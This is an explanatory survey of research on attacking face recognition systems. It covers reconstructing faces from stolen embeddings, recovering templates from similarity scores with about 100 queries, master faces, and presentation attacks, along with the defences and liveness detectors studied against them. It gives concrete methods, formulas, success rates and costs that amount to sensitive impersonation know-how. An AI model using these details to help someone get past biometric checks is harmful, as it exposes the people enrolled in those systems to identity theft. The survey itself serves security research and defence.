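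In 2017, Mai and colleagues published the first systematic test of whether faces can be reconstructed from the embeddings of deep networks. Their inverter, NbNet, enlarges an embedding in stages into a picture of 160 by 160 pixels. Such networks tend to waste capacity by computing the same detail repeatedly, so at each stage NbNet derives some of its intermediate results from neighbouring ones. It also needed more training faces than the available collections held, so the researchers added artificial ones.

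In a test on LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, mostly from news reports, NbNet rebuilt faces from FaceNet templates. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the recogniser accepted 95.20% of the rebuilt faces when it compared them with the photographs used to make the templates, but only 58.05% when it compared them with other photographs of the same people.

The second test is harder because two deviations combine. The rebuilt face's embedding differs from the stolen one by some angle, and so does the other photograph's, because light, pose and expression have changed. In a space of 512 dimensions, two unrelated deviations are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the similarities roughly multiply. If the rebuilt face has a similarity of 0.80 to the stolen embedding and the other photograph has one of 0.60, their similarity to each other is about 0.80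 × 0.60, or 0.48. A threshold of 0.53 would accept the rebuilt face in the first test and reject it in the second.

The relevant figure depends on the thief's goal. The higher figure applies to logging in at the bank whose templates leaked, because the bank still compares each login with the same template unless it changes something. The lower figure applies if the thief tries another bank, where the customer enrolled with a different selfie. It also applies to finding other pictures of the victim, although a search can succeed without a match that passes a strict threshold. In FERET, a collection of portraits, 92.84% of NbNet's reconstructed faces returned a different photograph of the right person as the first result.

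### Borrowing a face generator

NbNet had to learn to generate faces from scratch, and its images tended to be blurry. Later attacks used StyleGAN, a network already trained to generate photorealistic faces from lists of random numbers. The attacker only has to find the list that makes StyleGAN generate the right person's face.

Some researchers trained a small network to translate embeddings into StyleGAN's input, or into the intermediate values it computes from that input. Others searched for a suitable input by trial and error. They generated a face, measured how close its embedding was to the stolen one, changed the input, and kept the changes that brought the two closer. This search requires no training but takes much longer for each face. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, timed one such method at 111 seconds per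 face, compared with about three seconds for the trained networks.

StyleGAN's faces look real, but they often have generic features. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks smoothed over the details of the eyes, nose and mouth. Its method uses CLIP, a network that relates images to text descriptions, to add information about these features before translating the template into a form StyleGAN can use.

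### One linear layer and a large generator

Arc2Face, published in 2024, is a face generator that takes an embedding and draws new pictures of the person it belongs to. Its developers further trained Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, on 42 million pictures of faces. Arc2Face can therefore already turn embeddings from the one recogniser it was built around back into faces.

*Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, Idiap Research Institute, 2024) extended Arc2Face to embeddings from other recognisers. It adds a single linear layer, called an adapter, that translates a stolen embedding into the form Arc2Face expects. Arc2Face then generates the face image. The adapter is the same kind of map that links embeddings across databases.

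The adapter was trained on 60,000 portraits from FFHQ, a collection of unnamed photographs from the web, but far fewer would have been enough. After a third of a second of training on 500 portraits, the rebuilt faces fooled an ArcFace recogniser in 89.3% of attempts on the LFW benchmark. With 10,000 portraits the rate rose to 95.7%, and adding more did not improve it. Attacks on weaker recognisers needed more portraits. Against one called RepVGG, the success rate rose from 43.7% with 500 portraits to 66.7% with 10,000.

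The table gives the results on LFW at an FMR of 0.1%. The last column shows how often each recogniser accepted faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates, as when a thief steals templates from one company and uses the rebuilt faces to attack another.

| Attacked recogniser | TMR for genuine photographs | Success with its own templates | Success with ArcFace templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 96.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
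| ElasticFace | 94.7% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Swin | 87.8% | 88.4% | 86.7% |
| HRNet | 78.4% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| AttentionNet | 72.8% | 78.7% | 73.4% |
| RepVGG | 58.1% | 67.1% | 52.5% |

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues concluded that more accurate recognisers are more vulnerable. The recognisers in the table rank in the same order by accuracy and by attack success, probably because a recogniser that is good at matching different pictures of one person also matches a good reconstruction of that person's face. The weaker recognisers resisted the attack mainly because they rejected everyone more often, including their own users. RepVGG rejected a third of the rebuilt faces and over 40% of the genuine photographs, so it would not be a sensible choice for security.

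Success rates fell surprisingly little after transfer to another recogniser, but all six networks had been trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs, which may have made their embeddings unusually similar. LFW also contains many public figures, and some of them may have been among Arc2Face's 42 million training pictures, which could have inflated the results. This is less of a concern for MOBIO, a set of recordings that 150 people made with mobile devices. Success rates on MOBIO were between 98.6% and 100% with a recogniser's own templates, and between 84% and 99.5% after transfer from ArcFace.

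The Idiap researchers also ran older attacks on the same ArcFace templates from LFW. The best version of NbNet succeeded in 62% of attempts, a 2023 translator for StyleGAN in 77%, and the best trial-and-error search in 87%. A convolutional network from 2023, which draws faces from scratch as NbNet does, reached 91%. Its pictures were low-resolution and obviously unrealistic, so a picture evidently does not have to be realistic to fool a recogniser.

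### Inverters from 2026

*LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) describes an inverter designed to produce a better likeness from a face template. Separate networks generate the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, and another generates the skin. A larger network then combines these layers and adds the hair and background. It receives the template again because the layers alone lose too much of the person's identity. Without this second input, the rate at which reconstructions matched another photograph of the same person fell from 95% to 14%.

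*GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, describes a way to reconstruct faces when the thief doesn't know which recogniser produced the embeddings. When inverters built for ArcFace were given embeddings from other recognisers in the paper's tests, the faces they produced generally matched the victim about as often as a stranger's face would. GMoE-FTI instead uses five translators, each trained on one family of recognisers. Another network estimates which family an embedding comes from and weights the five results accordingly, and StyleGAN then generates the face.

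The following success rates are for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. DSCasConv is a convolutional inverter from 2024. AgeDB is a collection of 16,488 photographs of 568 famous people at widely different ages.

| Inverter | Templates | Test set | Same photograph | Another photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NbNet (2017) | FaceNet | LFW | 95.20% | 58.05% |
| StyleGAN translator (2023) | ArcFace | LFW | 99.80% | 69.80% |
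| DSCasConv (2024) | ArcFace | LFW | 99.98% | 98.36% |
| LBFTI (2026) | ArcFace | LFW | 99.92% | 95.09% |
| LBFTI (2026) | ArcFace | AgeDB | 99.07% | 32.99% |
| GMoE-FTI (2026) | ArcFace | LFW | 99.15% | 57.20% |
| GMoE-FTI (2026) | Six recognisers absent from its training | LFW | 25–37% | 15–17% |

With ArcFace at this threshold, an attacker can almost always use a reconstructed face to get back into the system that leaked the template. Matching other photographs of the person is harder, especially if they show the person at a different age. Faces reconstructed by LBFTI matched other photographs 95% of the time on LFW but only 33% on AgeDB. Some recognisers that weren't used to create the faces also accepted them. On LFW, ElasticFace matched 94% of them to another photograph, and FaceNet matched 60%.

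The LBFTI paper compares its method only with attacks that use StyleGAN, and LBFTI does much better than they do. But the same group's later paper includes DSCasConv, which scores even higher for ArcFace on LFW. If LBFTI is an advance at all, it is therefore in likeness. GMoE-FTI does worse than the specialised inverters on ArcFace templates, and its success rate of 25% to 37% on unfamiliar templates is low, though far above the 0.1% expected by chance. A thief who can run a few hundred photographs through the right recogniser would probably do better with a linear adapter.

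Success rates from different research groups can't be compared reliably. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found that the 2023 StyleGAN translator succeeded 49% of the time against ArcFace on AgeDB at an FMR of 0.1%. Shen and colleagues report 99% against the same photograph and 24% against others for the same attack, data set and nominal FMR. The two groups used different test procedures, and possibly different versions of ArcFace. So the similar rates for the Arc2Face adapter (95.7%) and LBFTI (95.09%) do not show that the two methods are equally good.

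### Part of an embedding

An operator might split each template between two servers so that an intruder on one gets only half of the numbers. Han and colleagues tested whether faces can be reconstructed from such partial embeddings. They trained a translator for another image generator on complete embeddings, then gave it incomplete ones with zeros in place of the missing numbers. With half of the numbers, the pictures still showed the general structure of the person's face. With less than 30%, the pictures had visible flaws, but an ArcFace recogniser still accepted 32.5% of them, compared with 76% of those made from complete embeddings. Both figures are for a lenient FMR of 1%.

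Fragments of an embedding work so well because they remain similar to the whole. If all the numbers in an embedding are of similar size, keeping a share p of them and setting the rest to zero leaves a list with a similarity of √p to the original, which is 0.71 for half of the numbers and 0.55 for 30%. Two random pictures of one person averaged 0.60 in the tests by Dai, Taha and colleagues, so half an embedding can resemble the whole more closely than a second photograph would.

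Linking should also work with only part of an embedding. The thief would compare the numbers they have with those in the same positions of other embeddings. With half of the numbers, chance similarities between strangers are about 1.4 times as large, which makes false matches more common but leaves many true ones detectable. Cutting a template in two is therefore poor protection, and some inverters can even reconstruct faces from templates that have gone through a protective transformation.

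### Conditions that a real thief would face

Almost all of these experiments fed the rebuilt face directly into the recogniser, which Mai and colleagues and the Idiap team both describe as a simplification. A real thief would also have to get past the camera and any check for a live person, and the success rates above don't account for either.

The studies also assume black-box access to a recogniser that returns embeddings. This is realistic for public networks and for commercial software that the thief can buy and run. It is less realistic for online services, because most return only a similarity score, although an attacker may still be able to estimate the embedding from that score. Kim and colleagues regard inversion as the more demanding kind of attack partly because the thief must first steal a template.

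LBFTI and GMoE-FTI may require even more access to the recogniser than their papers state. Both train their inverters to make the rebuilt face's template closer to the stolen one. This usually means calculating backwards through the recogniser, which requires its internal parameters, but both papers assume that the attacker doesn't have them. That could matter for a company's private recogniser, though not for ArcFace, because anyone can download trained versions of it. The Idiap adapter avoids the problem because it is trained only on pairs of embeddings.

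For anyone who runs a bank or a border gate, the most important limitation of these studies is the thresholds they use. Most inversion studies stop at an FMR of one in 1,000, a thousand times more permissive than the one in a million at which NIST reports results. Among the earlier template attacks that Kim and colleagues list with a success rate, only one was tested at a stricter FMR than one in 1,000. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at an FMR of one in 10,000.

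Small errors in the rebuilt face matter more as the threshold rises. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, the attacker started from an imperfect estimate of the victim's embedding. The rebuilt faces had a mean similarity of 0.46 to the target, and a hypothetical inverter that made no errors of its own would have raised this to 0.53. If the threshold is 0.53 and the second photograph has a similarity of 0.60, the multiplication rule requires a rebuilt face with a similarity of at least 0.88 to the stolen embedding. If the second photograph is a closer match, at 0.77, then 0.69 is enough. Success at strict thresholds will therefore depend heavily on how much the victim's pictures vary, and the figures for 0.1% cannot be assumed to hold there.

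### A match for a machine and a likeness for a person

A recogniser accepts a rebuilt face if its embedding is close enough, whatever the picture looks like to a person. The Idiap researchers found that some faces rebuilt by their own attack showed the person at the wrong age, and in some cases with a different ethnicity. Unusual poses and expressions also caused problems. The embedding may contain too little information about these traits, in which case the generator fills them in based on the faces it was trained on.

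Few studies have asked people to judge rebuilt faces. Shen and colleagues tested LBFTI's faces in an online questionnaire with 156 valid responses. Participants saw a rebuilt face and tried to pick the original from four photographs. They were right 91.79% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But the three wrong answers were random people from LFW, and participants could often have excluded them by sex, age or skin colour. The result shows that the rebuilt faces keep a person's general appearance, but not that a border guard would accept one or that a colleague would recognise the face without options to choose from.

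In a second part of the questionnaire, participants saw an original photograph and chose the most similar of four rebuilt versions, one from LBFTI and three from StyleGAN methods. LBFTI received 85% of the votes. Participants therefore judged its versions the closest of the four, but the result doesn't show that they were good likenesses.

Automatic measures of likeness can mislead. Shen and colleagues compared the pixels around the eyes, nose and mouth in the rebuilt and original pictures. When CLIP-FTI was given templates from FaceNet, for which it was not trained, its faces matched the victims no better than chance. But they were closer to the originals on the pixel measure than GMoE-FTI's faces, 99% of which the recogniser accepted. A bland, average face probably scores well on this measure because it is not very different from anyone's.

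A rebuilt face is most useful to a thief who wants a name when a search service accepts pictures but not embeddings. NbNet's results on FERET suggest that even an early inverter could support such a search, at least among portraits taken under similar conditions. Showing the picture to people who might know the victim is less reliable because the generator may have guessed the age, hair and skin. If the thief already has named photographs, comparing their embeddings with the stolen one is simpler and more accurate than rebuilding the face.

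## Can an attacker impersonate someone without stealing the database?

An attacker can sometimes work out a person's embedding without stealing the database. Many recognisers return a similarity score with each comparison, which measures how close the victim's embedding is to that of the submitted face. With enough scores, the attacker can calculate the victim's embedding, use template inversion to turn it into a picture, and submit the picture to impersonate the victim. An attacker who sees no scores can try "master faces", pictures designed to match as many people as possible.

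### How scores locate an embedding

If all embeddings have length 1, each score for a known face gives one linear equation in the 512 unknown numbers of the victim's template, so 512 independent scores determine all of them. The calculation is simplest when the submitted faces, called probes, have mutually perpendicular embeddings, because each score is then the template's coordinate along that probe's embedding.

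The customer's template in the three-number example was (2, 1, 2). Suppose an attacker who doesn't know it submits three probes with the embeddings (−1, −2, −2), (2, 1, −2) and (2, −2, 1). These are mutually perpendicular and have length 3, like the template. The system returns scores of −0.89, 0.11 and 0.44, and with a threshold of 0.6 it rejects all three. But the attacker can multiply each probe by its score and add up the results:

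−0.89 × (−1, −2, −2) + 0.11 × (2, 1, −2) + 0.44 × (2, −2, 1) = (2, 1, 2)

Apart from rounding, this matches the template. The attacker could have skipped the probe that scored 0.11, since the other two give an estimate with a similarity of 0.99 to the template. Skipping the probe that scored −0.89 would have left a similarity of only 0.46. A few probes are therefore enough if they cover the directions in which the victim's embedding is large.

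In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) tested the full calculation on the encrypted templates of 300 people. With 512 or 513 scores per person, depending on the similarity measure, they recovered templates that the system accepted every time. Encryption didn't prevent this because the system needs accurate scores to work. However, their attacker can submit any list of numbers as an embedding, which an ordinary user with a camera can't do.

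In *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision*, Bassit, Hahn and colleagues (2025) used embeddings of computer-generated faces as probes. The attack needed 50 to 192 scores for the median victim, depending on the threshold and on how the system rounded its numbers. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the researchers stopped counting at the first success and gave the attacker the same recogniser as the target.

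### From 300,000 queries to 100

Early attacks used scores less efficiently. They changed a picture, checked whether the score rose, and kept the change if it did. This method uses each score only to tell whether a change helped, so it needs a huge number of scores. An attack from 2020 built greyscale faces out of blurred spots and took 300,000 queries per face. It also needed the length of the embedding, which most systems don't reveal.

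In *Darker than Black-Box* (2021), Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues reduced this to 50,000 queries, using scores alone. They searched mixtures of eigenfaces, basic patterns that add up to a face when combined in the right proportions. Random mixtures of 1,024 eigenfaces look roughly like faces, so the search wastes few queries on meaningless images. It sometimes got stuck on the wrong person, so the researchers started it ten times and continued with the most promising attempt. The attacked recogniser, ArcFace, gave the finished faces a mean similarity of 0.97 to the victims, but FaceNet, which was not used in the search, gave them only 0.62.

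*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the attack. It submits two slightly different faces at each step and uses the difference between their scores to estimate how to change the face next. The paper gives both 20,000 and 40,000 as the number of queries per face, but the higher number fits its description of about 20,000 steps with two queries each. After 20,000 to 25,000 steps, the similarity measured by FaceNet stopped rising while the attacked recogniser's scores kept going up, because the search was by then exploiting peculiarities of the attacked network.

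Treating scores as coordinates greatly reduced the number of queries an attacker needs. In *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024) prepared 100 face-like pictures whose embeddings are almost perpendicular in a public recogniser. They submitted the pictures to the target, estimated the victim's embedding from the scores, and turned that estimate into a face. This works on an unknown recogniser because different recognisers arrange faces in much the same way. The attack succeeded more than 20% of the time against Amazon's face comparison service and more than 96% of the time against CosFace, a public recogniser.

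The probes are the same for every victim and none depends on an earlier answer, so an attacker can send them in any order and spread them over weeks. Trial-and-error searches, by contrast, produce long series of similar pictures, which a provider can learn to detect.

### Passing a strict threshold

The figure of 20% was for Amazon's default threshold of 80. At 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the 2024 attack almost always fails. In *Breaking High Confidence* (August 2026), Kim and colleagues traced the failure to three errors and reduced each of them. (The lead authors of the two papers are different people named Kim, but the teams overlap.) The distance between the victim's embedding and that of the forged face is at most the sum of these errors:

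- **Mismatch:** the attacker interprets the scores with a public recogniser whose embeddings differ somewhat from the target's.
- **Missing directions:** 100 scores cannot determine 512 numbers, so the estimate lacks whatever part of the embedding lies outside the probes' directions.
- **Inversion:** the picture's embedding is not exactly the one that the attacker estimated.

The researchers measured the effect of each error on LFW, a set of news photographs. With all three errors present, the forged faces had a mean similarity of 0.33 to the victims, and about 0.2% of them passed a threshold set for an FMR of one in a million. Removing the mismatch raised the mean to 0.46, and a perfect inverter raised it to 0.53. Choosing the best 100 directions then raised it to 0.64, and more than 97% of the forged faces passed. A random choice of 100 perpendicular directions out of 512 would give a similarity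 of only about √(100/512), or 0.44.

To reduce the mismatch, the attacker asks the target system to compare the probes with one another. If it finds two supposedly perpendicular probes slightly similar, the attacker can allow for that. Write A for the matrix whose rows are the probes' embeddings in the public recogniser, S for the target's similarities between the probes, and s for the victim's scores. The corrected estimate is

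ŷ = Aᵀ S⁻¹ s

When the probes are exactly perpendicular, S⁻¹ has no effect and the formula reduces to the sum from the three-number example. The correction comes from *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) and requires 4,950 comparisons between the attacker's own pictures. The figure of 100 queries excludes these comparisons because they don't involve the victim and the attacker makes them only once.

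The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a large collection of embeddings varies most, to get the missing directions. They also built a better inverter, which raised the similarity between the intended embedding and the actual embedding of the picture from 0.88 to 0.98. The table shows the attack success rate against Amazon on LFW, with 100 queries per victim.

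| Attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack, repeated in 2026 | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| With the mismatch correction | 70.89% | 48.98% | 2.83% |
| With better directions | 99.60% | 97.37% | 46.68% |
| With both | 99.67% | 98.20% | 56.10% |
| With both and the new inverter | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |

At threshold 99, the complete attack also succeeded 95.24% of the time on a set that pairs frontal with profile photographs, and 96.87% of the time on AgeDB. Amazon's fees were about 20 cents for the first victim and 10 cents for each later one.

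Against three open recognisers, the attack succeeded on LFW between 32.63% and 89.27% of the time at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. The mismatch correction made little difference in these tests. The most resistant recogniser differed from the attacker's own in network design, training photographs and training loss, but the attack still succeeded against it 99.63% of the time at an FMR of one in 100,000.

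The drop from 99.63% to 32.63% occurs because the estimated threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.52 between the two settings. One possible reason for the rise is that the photo collection used to set the threshold contains some people under two names, so pictures of the same person would be counted as false matches with very high similarity scores. If so, the true threshold for one false match in a million is lower, and the attack is stronger than reported. The higher threshold also rejects many legitimate users. On AgeDB, where pictures of one person can be decades apart, this recogniser accepted only 32% of genuine pairs. It accepted 50% of the forged faces, which had the advantage of being made to match the exact photograph on file.

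The test favoured the attacker in two other ways. The researchers derived their probes and trained their inverter on a large collection of celebrity photographs, so the attack may work better on the public figures in LFW than on private individuals. They also sent the forged pictures directly to the software instead of showing them to a camera. The forged faces barely resemble the victims to a human eye, so the attack would probably fail wherever a person looks at the picture.

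### Hiding, rounding and limiting scores

All these results assume that the attacker sees scores for comparisons with the victim's template. A customer who logs in to a bank normally sees only whether the login worked. Amazon returns the score to the bank's software, so the attacker would have to be an insider or find an app that passes the score on. Kim and colleagues consider hiding scores an incomplete solution because insiders could still see them, but it does prevent everyone else from using this attack.

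An attacker can in principle recover the template even if the system hides its scores. Rahimi and colleagues also showed how to calculate it from yes-or-no answers. The attacker first finds one embedding that the system accepts, then moves away from it in a random direction and narrows down the point where the system starts to reject. These boundary points are all the same distance from the template, so they lie on a sphere centred on it, and 513 of them are enough to calculate the centre. With 20 queries per point, the attack took about 10,400 attempts at an FMR of 1% and 11,300 at 0.1%.

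Most systems would block an account long before that. The 10,260 queries for the boundary points would take more than five years at five attempts a day. A strict threshold also makes the first step much harder, since finding an accepted face by chance takes one million attempts on average at an FMR of one in a million. As with the calculation from scores, the attacker must be able to submit made-up embeddings.

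A limit on attempts protects much less if the system reveals scores. At five attempts a day, 100 queries take only 20 days. Bassit and colleagues point out that an attacker can send queries in batches and wait for the counter to reset. Some systems reset it after a successful login, so the real customer's logins could give the attacker more attempts. A long-term limit on failed attempts per account would prevent this. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the success rate at Amazon's threshold of 99 was low with few queries and rose sharply after about 50.

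Limits on logins don't stop an operator who can add fake people to a gallery. Bassit and colleagues describe a company that wants to learn about its visitors and receives scores from a separate, encrypted database. The company enrols a set of artificial faces once. Each search for a real visitor's face then gives the company scores against all the artificial faces, so it can calculate the visitor's embedding from a single visit.

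Rounding helps only if it is coarse. Rounding 100 cosines to two decimals makes almost no difference, because it adds a total error of about 0.03 to an estimate whose length is around 0.64. Bassit and colleagues tested encryption methods that round the embeddings, and in one case the scores too. At an FMR of one in 100,000, this cut the attack's success rate with 400 scores from 100% to 68–70%, but with 4,000 scores the rate was about 91%. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) also found that rounding did not stop a trial-and-error search.

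Rounding might work better for confidence scores like Amazon's, which give all dissimilar faces scores in a narrow range near zero. In the conversion Kim and colleagues used, a cosine of 0 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.2 out of 100, and a cosine of 0.1 to about 2.3. Most of the 100 probes fall in this range, and if the service returned only whole numbers, most of their scores would be 0. Honest customers would lose little, because they don't need to distinguish 0.2 from 0.4. An attacker could respond by starting from a face that already scores higher, but this would take more queries. None of these papers tested this defence against the 100-probe attack.

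Changing the recogniser is another option. Kim and colleagues tested one trained to spread its embeddings more evenly, which makes any 100 directions less informative. The attack's success rate at an FMR of one in a million was 41%, compared with 85% and 89% for two other recognisers of the same size. Another recogniser, designed to arrange faces differently from public networks, reduced the rate to 0.13%. But the attacker in this test kept using the same public recogniser, and a real attacker might look for one more similar to the target's.

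### Master faces

An attacker who gets only a few yes-or-no answers cannot calculate anything about the victim. The simplest strategy is to submit random strangers' faces. The chance of success is roughly the number of attempts times the false match rate (FMR), so five attempts at an FMR of one in 10,000 would succeed about 0.05% of the time.

Master faces are meant to improve on this. Embeddings of real people are not evenly spread, so a face in a crowded region matches more people than a random face does. In 2020 and 2021, researchers searched the output of face generators for the pictures that matched the most people in a collection, and reported that a few such pictures could impersonate many people. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that several later studies found this worked only on outdated recognisers. A master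 face made for one recogniser also lost its advantage on another, so against an unknown modern system it was no better than a stranger's photograph.

Paik and colleagues revived the idea by having the attacker use the same commercial face recognition service as the target company. Many companies use such a service and disclose which one. The attacker can open an account with it and compare their own pictures, without access to the company or its customers.

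The service returns only similarities, but these are enough to reconstruct how it arranges faces. If the columns of a matrix A are the unknown embeddings, the table of similarities between them is S = AᵀA. The attacker can find a matrix L with LᵀL = S, and L equals A apart from a rotation. The rotation doesn't matter here because it preserves the distances between people, and therefore the crowded regions.

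The attacker next chooses, say, five points so that as many people as possible lie within the threshold of at least one. The researchers grouped the embeddings of 93,431 people into clusters, then repeatedly picked the cluster centre that covered the most people not yet covered. They used the 2024 score attack to turn these centres into faces. This attack needs no scores from any victim here, because the attacker can calculate the similarity between a centre and any picture. The preparation cost about 100 dollars with Amazon.

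The table shows the share of people in LFW whom the attacker could impersonate on Amazon's service. The fourth column gives the share for master faces made with a public recogniser, without using Amazon's scores.

| FMR | Attempts | Random faces | Master faces, public recogniser | Master faces, Amazon's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.493% | 0.429% | 1.365% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 2.920% | 3.685% | 5.218% |
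| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.049% | 0.039% | 0.143% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.294% | 0.468% | 0.817% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007% | 0% | 0.046% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.041% | 0.065% | 0.114% |

With five attempts, the master faces made with a public recogniser did no better than random faces, which agrees with the earlier doubts. Those made with Amazon's scores roughly tripled the attacker's chances in most tests. Across Amazon and the open recognisers, the improvement ranged from 1.75 to 9.5 times at false match rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Both extremes are unreliable because they come from the one in 100,000 setting, where very few people match. On a second collection of 10,572 people, Amazon's success rate of 0.014% is only one or two people.

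A 0.143% chance is still poor for an attacker who wants to get into one particular account, but it is more useful to one who would accept any account. Five attempts on each of 100,000 accounts would open about 143 of them instead of 49, provided nobody detected and stopped the attack during its nearly 500,000 failed logins.

The danger is greater at a door that opens for anyone enrolled. If one set of attempts matches a given person with probability ρ, the chance of matching at least one of N enrolled people is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N, assuming the matches are independent. With 1,000 employees, an FMR of one in 10,000 and five attempts, random faces would open the door 39% of the time and the master faces 76%. Because even random faces would succeed so often, this threshold is far too lenient for such a door.

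The master faces made for Amazon all look like white men, but they also matched women and people of other ethnicities. Paik and colleagues say the faces look this way because white men are overrepresented in the web photographs used for the probes. A guard watching the camera would notice many of these mismatches.

A bank can't prevent this attack by hiding its own scores, because the attacker gets scores from the bank's supplier. Paik and colleagues suggest that suppliers add random noise to their scores to make the reconstructed arrangement of faces less accurate, but they did not test this. The bank can allow fewer attempts and set a stricter threshold. In the table, tightening the threshold from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 cut the success of five master faces by about two thirds.

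## How do attackers fool the camera, and how well are they detected?

A thief with a picture of a customer's face still has to get it to the recogniser. At a door or a border gate, this usually means a presentation attack, in which the thief holds a print or screen up to the camera, or wears a mask or make-up. The recogniser itself offers little protection because it is trained to disregard light, sharpness and background, so a decent copy of a face gets nearly the same embedding as the face. Many systems therefore add a presentation attack detector, a separate program that estimates whether a live person is in front of the camera, regardless of whose face it is.

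### What each attack needs from a stolen record

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | One frontal portrait | Flatness, paper texture, visible edges, no blinking |
| Photograph or video on a screen | One portrait, or a video if the system expects movement | Flatness, glare, patterns from the screen's pixels, a dark image in infrared |
| Paper mask | One portrait | Paper texture, wrong depth, stiff features |
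| Silicone mask | The shape of the face, ideally from several views | No pulse, unusual reflection in infrared, seams around the eyes and mouth |
| Make-up | One portrait, and an attacker who already resembles the victim | Very little, because the skin, depth, pulse and movement are real |

Most of the leaked records described earlier contain enough to print a face or show it on a screen. A silicone mask requires more, because a single frontal picture doesn't show how far the nose and cheeks stick out. A video of the customer turning their head would show this. A thief who has only an embedding must first reconstruct a face from it.

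A detector that flagged make-up would reject many honest users, so the main defence against make-up attacks is a strict match threshold in the face recogniser.

### How detectors look for a live person

The simplest detectors examine a single colour picture. Paper and glass reflect light differently from skin, and photographing a screen often produces wavy patterns where its pixels interfere with the camera's. *SHIELD* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists several visible cues, including gloss, a lack of depth, and the edge of a phone or a sheet of paper.

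Extra sensors make some attacks much harder. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to return from each part of the scene, which exposes any flat picture, however sharp. A mask has real depth and can pass this test, but near-infrared light helps expose it because silicone and skin reflect that light differently. Most screens emit almost no near-infrared light, so a face on a screen looks dark to an infrared camera.

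Other detectors look for changes over time, such as blinking and slight involuntary swaying. Each heartbeat also pushes blood into the skin and changes its colour by an amount too small to see, but software can measure the change in a steady video. A print or a mask lacks this signal. However, a replayed video may contain the victim's pulse, and compression can erase the pulse from a genuine recording.

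A system can also ask the user to blink or turn their head, or it can flash a random sequence of colours and check that the face reflects them in the same order. A photograph can't respond, and a prerecorded video is unlikely to show the right movement at the right moment. But someone wearing a flexible mask can turn their head on request, and so can an attacker using live face-swapping software.

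Most modern detectors combine such cues with a learned classifier. The developer collects pictures of live people and of attacks, and trains a neural network to give the two groups different scores. The developer doesn't have to specify the cues, but the network may learn the wrong ones. If all the attacks in the training set were displayed on one tablet, the network may learn to recognize the tint of that tablet's screen.

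### Three error rates

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these detectors, defines separate measures for the detector and for the whole system:

- **Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):** the share of attacks that the detector takes for genuine.
- **Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):** the share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks.
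- **Impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR):** the share of attacks that the whole system accepts as the victim. If the system includes a detector, these attacks have both passed it and matched the victim's template.

A bank should care most about the IAPMR. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts with ready-made silicone masks and 1,000 with customers' photographs on a screen. The detector misses 200 masks and 50 photographs, so the APCER is 20% for masks and 5% for photographs. The recogniser matches only 1% of the masks that get through, because they resemble nobody in particular, so two attacks succeed. It matches 90% of the photographs that get through, so 45 succeed. The IAPMR is therefore 0.2% for masks and 4.5% for photographs, which makes photographs the bigger problem despite their lower APCER.

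Testing the detector and the recogniser separately is not enough to calculate the IAPMR. If the detector misses a share *a* of attacks and the recogniser matches a share *m* of them, the IAPMR is between *a* + *m* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *m*. If *a* is 10% and *m* is 50%, the IAPMR could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. For example, blurring a print might hide the paper's texture from the detector but also remove too much of the face for the recogniser to match it.

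### The NIST test of 2023

In early 2023, NIST invited developers to submit detectors for an independent test. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 detectors from 45 developers. NIST ran them on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones that it kept secret. The detectors received only stored colour pictures and videos, so the test did not cover depth sensors, infrared light or checks that ask the user to move.

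The table shows the share of impersonation attacks that detectors missed when their thresholds were set to reject 1% of genuine images. NIST disclosed an attack type only if several developers could detect it well, so the types that are hardest to detect remain unnamed. The last column shows the results for one detector, from the US company ID R&D, on all the attacks.

| Attack | Images | Best detector | Tenth-best detector | One ID R&D detector |
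|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges usually visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% | 42% |

The first two rows suggest that many detectors relied on the surroundings of the face. They did well when the picture showed the frame of the tablet or the hands holding it. When the view was too close to show either, every detector made more errors, and some made many more.

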